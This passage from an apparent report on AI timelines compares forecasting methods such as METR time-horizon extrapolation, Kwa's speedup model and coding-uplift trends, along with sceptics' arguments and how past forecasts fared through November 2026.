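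There is little evidence behind this row. Lifland and Jurkovic looked at how far agents' RE-Bench scores fall without "best-of-k" sampling, which means making several attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. The drop shows how much agents depend on automatic scoring, but they still have complete instructions, so the comparison does not show how they cope with a vague request.

No row covers working with colleagues. FutureSearch's forecasters added ten months for "anything else" mainly to account for this, as they explain in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. They thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was communication between agents. Even on a narrow project such as speeding up one piece of code, a team has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results. CooperBench later found agents failing at this kind of work, which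 suggests the gap is real but doesn't show that ten months was the right allowance for it.

One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* applies to any such list. People have poor intuitions about what a job requires, so they tend to discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. A reply in the same discussion grants that people once expected too much to follow from chess, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real coding than this one. Later experiments give the objection some support. In SWE-INTERACT, for example, agents often lost a user's earlier requirement while working on a later one, a gap the table doesn't list. FutureSearch's large allowance for unknowns is sensible, although nobody can derive its size from data.

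In their other method, Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought a six-month horizon, measured against top experts, would be enough on real work, but he required a ten-year horizon on METR's kind of task. The ratio between the two gives a k of 20, which adds about 19 months of delay if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. His 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

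### One growth parameter

Both Lifland and Jurkovic thought that the doubling time might change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking equally long, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more time. They reasoned that doublings might speed up because, for people at least, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

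The forecast changes greatly if each doubling of the horizon takes slightly more or less time than the last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time of the forecast, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about 16 doublings short of ten working years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the rest take equally long, agents reach ten working years in six years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they need three years, and if each takes 10% more, thirteen and a half. In the accelerating case, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

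The AI Futures Project replaced these methods in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Its main coding milestone is the "automated coder", which the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

According to Kwa, one parameter in this model can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The parameter sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes, and there is little data to estimate it. The 22-year range comes entirely from uncertainty about the shape of the benchmark trend and does not account for whether the trend holds on messier work.

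### Using the speedup instead

Kwa built a simpler model to avoid the problem, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does those tasks so fast that they take no human time, then:

Speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

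Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

The difficulty of the wider skills is now part of the parameter for how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Kwa guessed that AI would have to become between 4.5 and 67 times as efficient to go from automating half of the tasks to automating 73%. In the sensitivity test, slow automation was one of the two assumptions that delayed the forecast date most. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and suggests several ways to improve them, including a correction for the difference between real and benchmark horizons.

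The AI Futures Project also moved away from time horizons in August 2026, because it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

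Uplift has an advantage over the horizon because it is measured on engineers' real work. If an agent misreads a vague request and somebody has to redo the job, the lost time already lowers the uplift figure.

The extrapolation is less secure. An engineer can't become 20 times as fast unless the work that still needs a person shrinks to 5% of its original total. If finding out what colleagues want and getting changes accepted took a fifth of the engineer's time and agents couldn't help with either, the speedup could never exceed 5, however fast agents wrote code. A steady rise to 20 therefore assumes that agents will take over the wider work on schedule. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, raises a similar worry about "epistemics and alignment". Weakness in these areas has already held back uplift, but the trend could slow if they improve more slowly than technical skill and become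 the main limit.

The growth estimate also relies on staff surveys. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another about seven months later. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. The forecasters accept that employees probably exaggerate the uplift, but point out that a constant bias wouldn't produce growth this fast. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is already longer than the three and a half months calculated from the surveys after adjusting for one unusually strong model.

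### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before sharply changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

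All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

These forecasts don't add an allowance for vague requests or teamwork. Several of the simple methods behind them extend trends in research judgement, reported uplift, or the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These trends are more direct evidence about work than benchmark scores. However, METR's doubling refers to progress on well-specified tasks, so models could be improving twice as fast at those and more slowly at the rest of a job.

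In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether skill at AI research would carry over to other work. People who expect a slower transition often accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly give it other skills, because developers may first need data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR's findings about Anthropic do not bear on that dispute. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear criteria will hold AI back, but hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position.

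Engineering jobs fall between the two milestones. An AI company's engineers work for researchers who use agents all day and know how to brief them. The staff in the shop's finance department have never had to explain what they mean by a refund, so an agent that could replace the AI company's engineers could still misread the department's note.

### Organisations as the limit

Other sceptics accept fast technical progress but expect its effects to arrive slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

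Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Code review was a similar but smaller bottleneck at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

This position would still hold even if all the premises of the extrapolation argument were true. That argument is only about when agents will be able to do the job, and a firm may take years after that to reorganise around them. Someone has to give agents access to the finance team's records and decide who is responsible for a wrong export. The delay is probably shortest at AI companies, which have already rebuilt much of their own work around agents. Kapoor and colleagues also think institutions can reform bottlenecks, so they aren't predicting a fixed delay.

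They separately claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In this report's terms, they claim that the trend doesn't transfer. Their main evidence is the experiment in which reviewers rejected two papers written by research agents. That experiment shows a gap at one moment. Only repeated experiments, which they plan to run, could show that the gap is growing.

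### The record so far

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress on benchmarks. When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 on January 14, the longest time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress had been faster.

By early March, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts much too conservative. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was very uncertain, but the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now guessed that agents' time horizons would pass 100 hours by December. That guess may be too high, since news reports in November put the best models at about a work week. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so it may not be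 possible to check her new guess precisely.

An earlier forecast erred in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, possibly reaching an 8-hour horizon by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%, but AI's speedup of software research lagged far behind the other measures. They say this was partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large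 reversal in under three months suggests that the speedup is much harder to estimate than a benchmark score.

Very few forecasts about the wider work have clearly proved right or wrong. Experts wrongly expected AI to save developers time in METR's first trial. Most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators expected the research agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents mostly overcame them. OpenAI met its research intern goal on time, but only by its own definition and grading. The Redwood post's author underestimated a gap, expecting time horizons on easily verified tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, and now estimates 20 times.

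Anthropic has made a more demanding forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the forecast precisely enough to check and gives it about a 6% chance.

None of these forecasts gives a date by which agents will notice missing requirements as often as a new hire does. A forecaster could now predict, for example, what share of the gaps in HiL-Bench tasks the best model will ask about a year from now. To connect that prediction to a job, researchers would also have to give the same tasks to some junior engineers.
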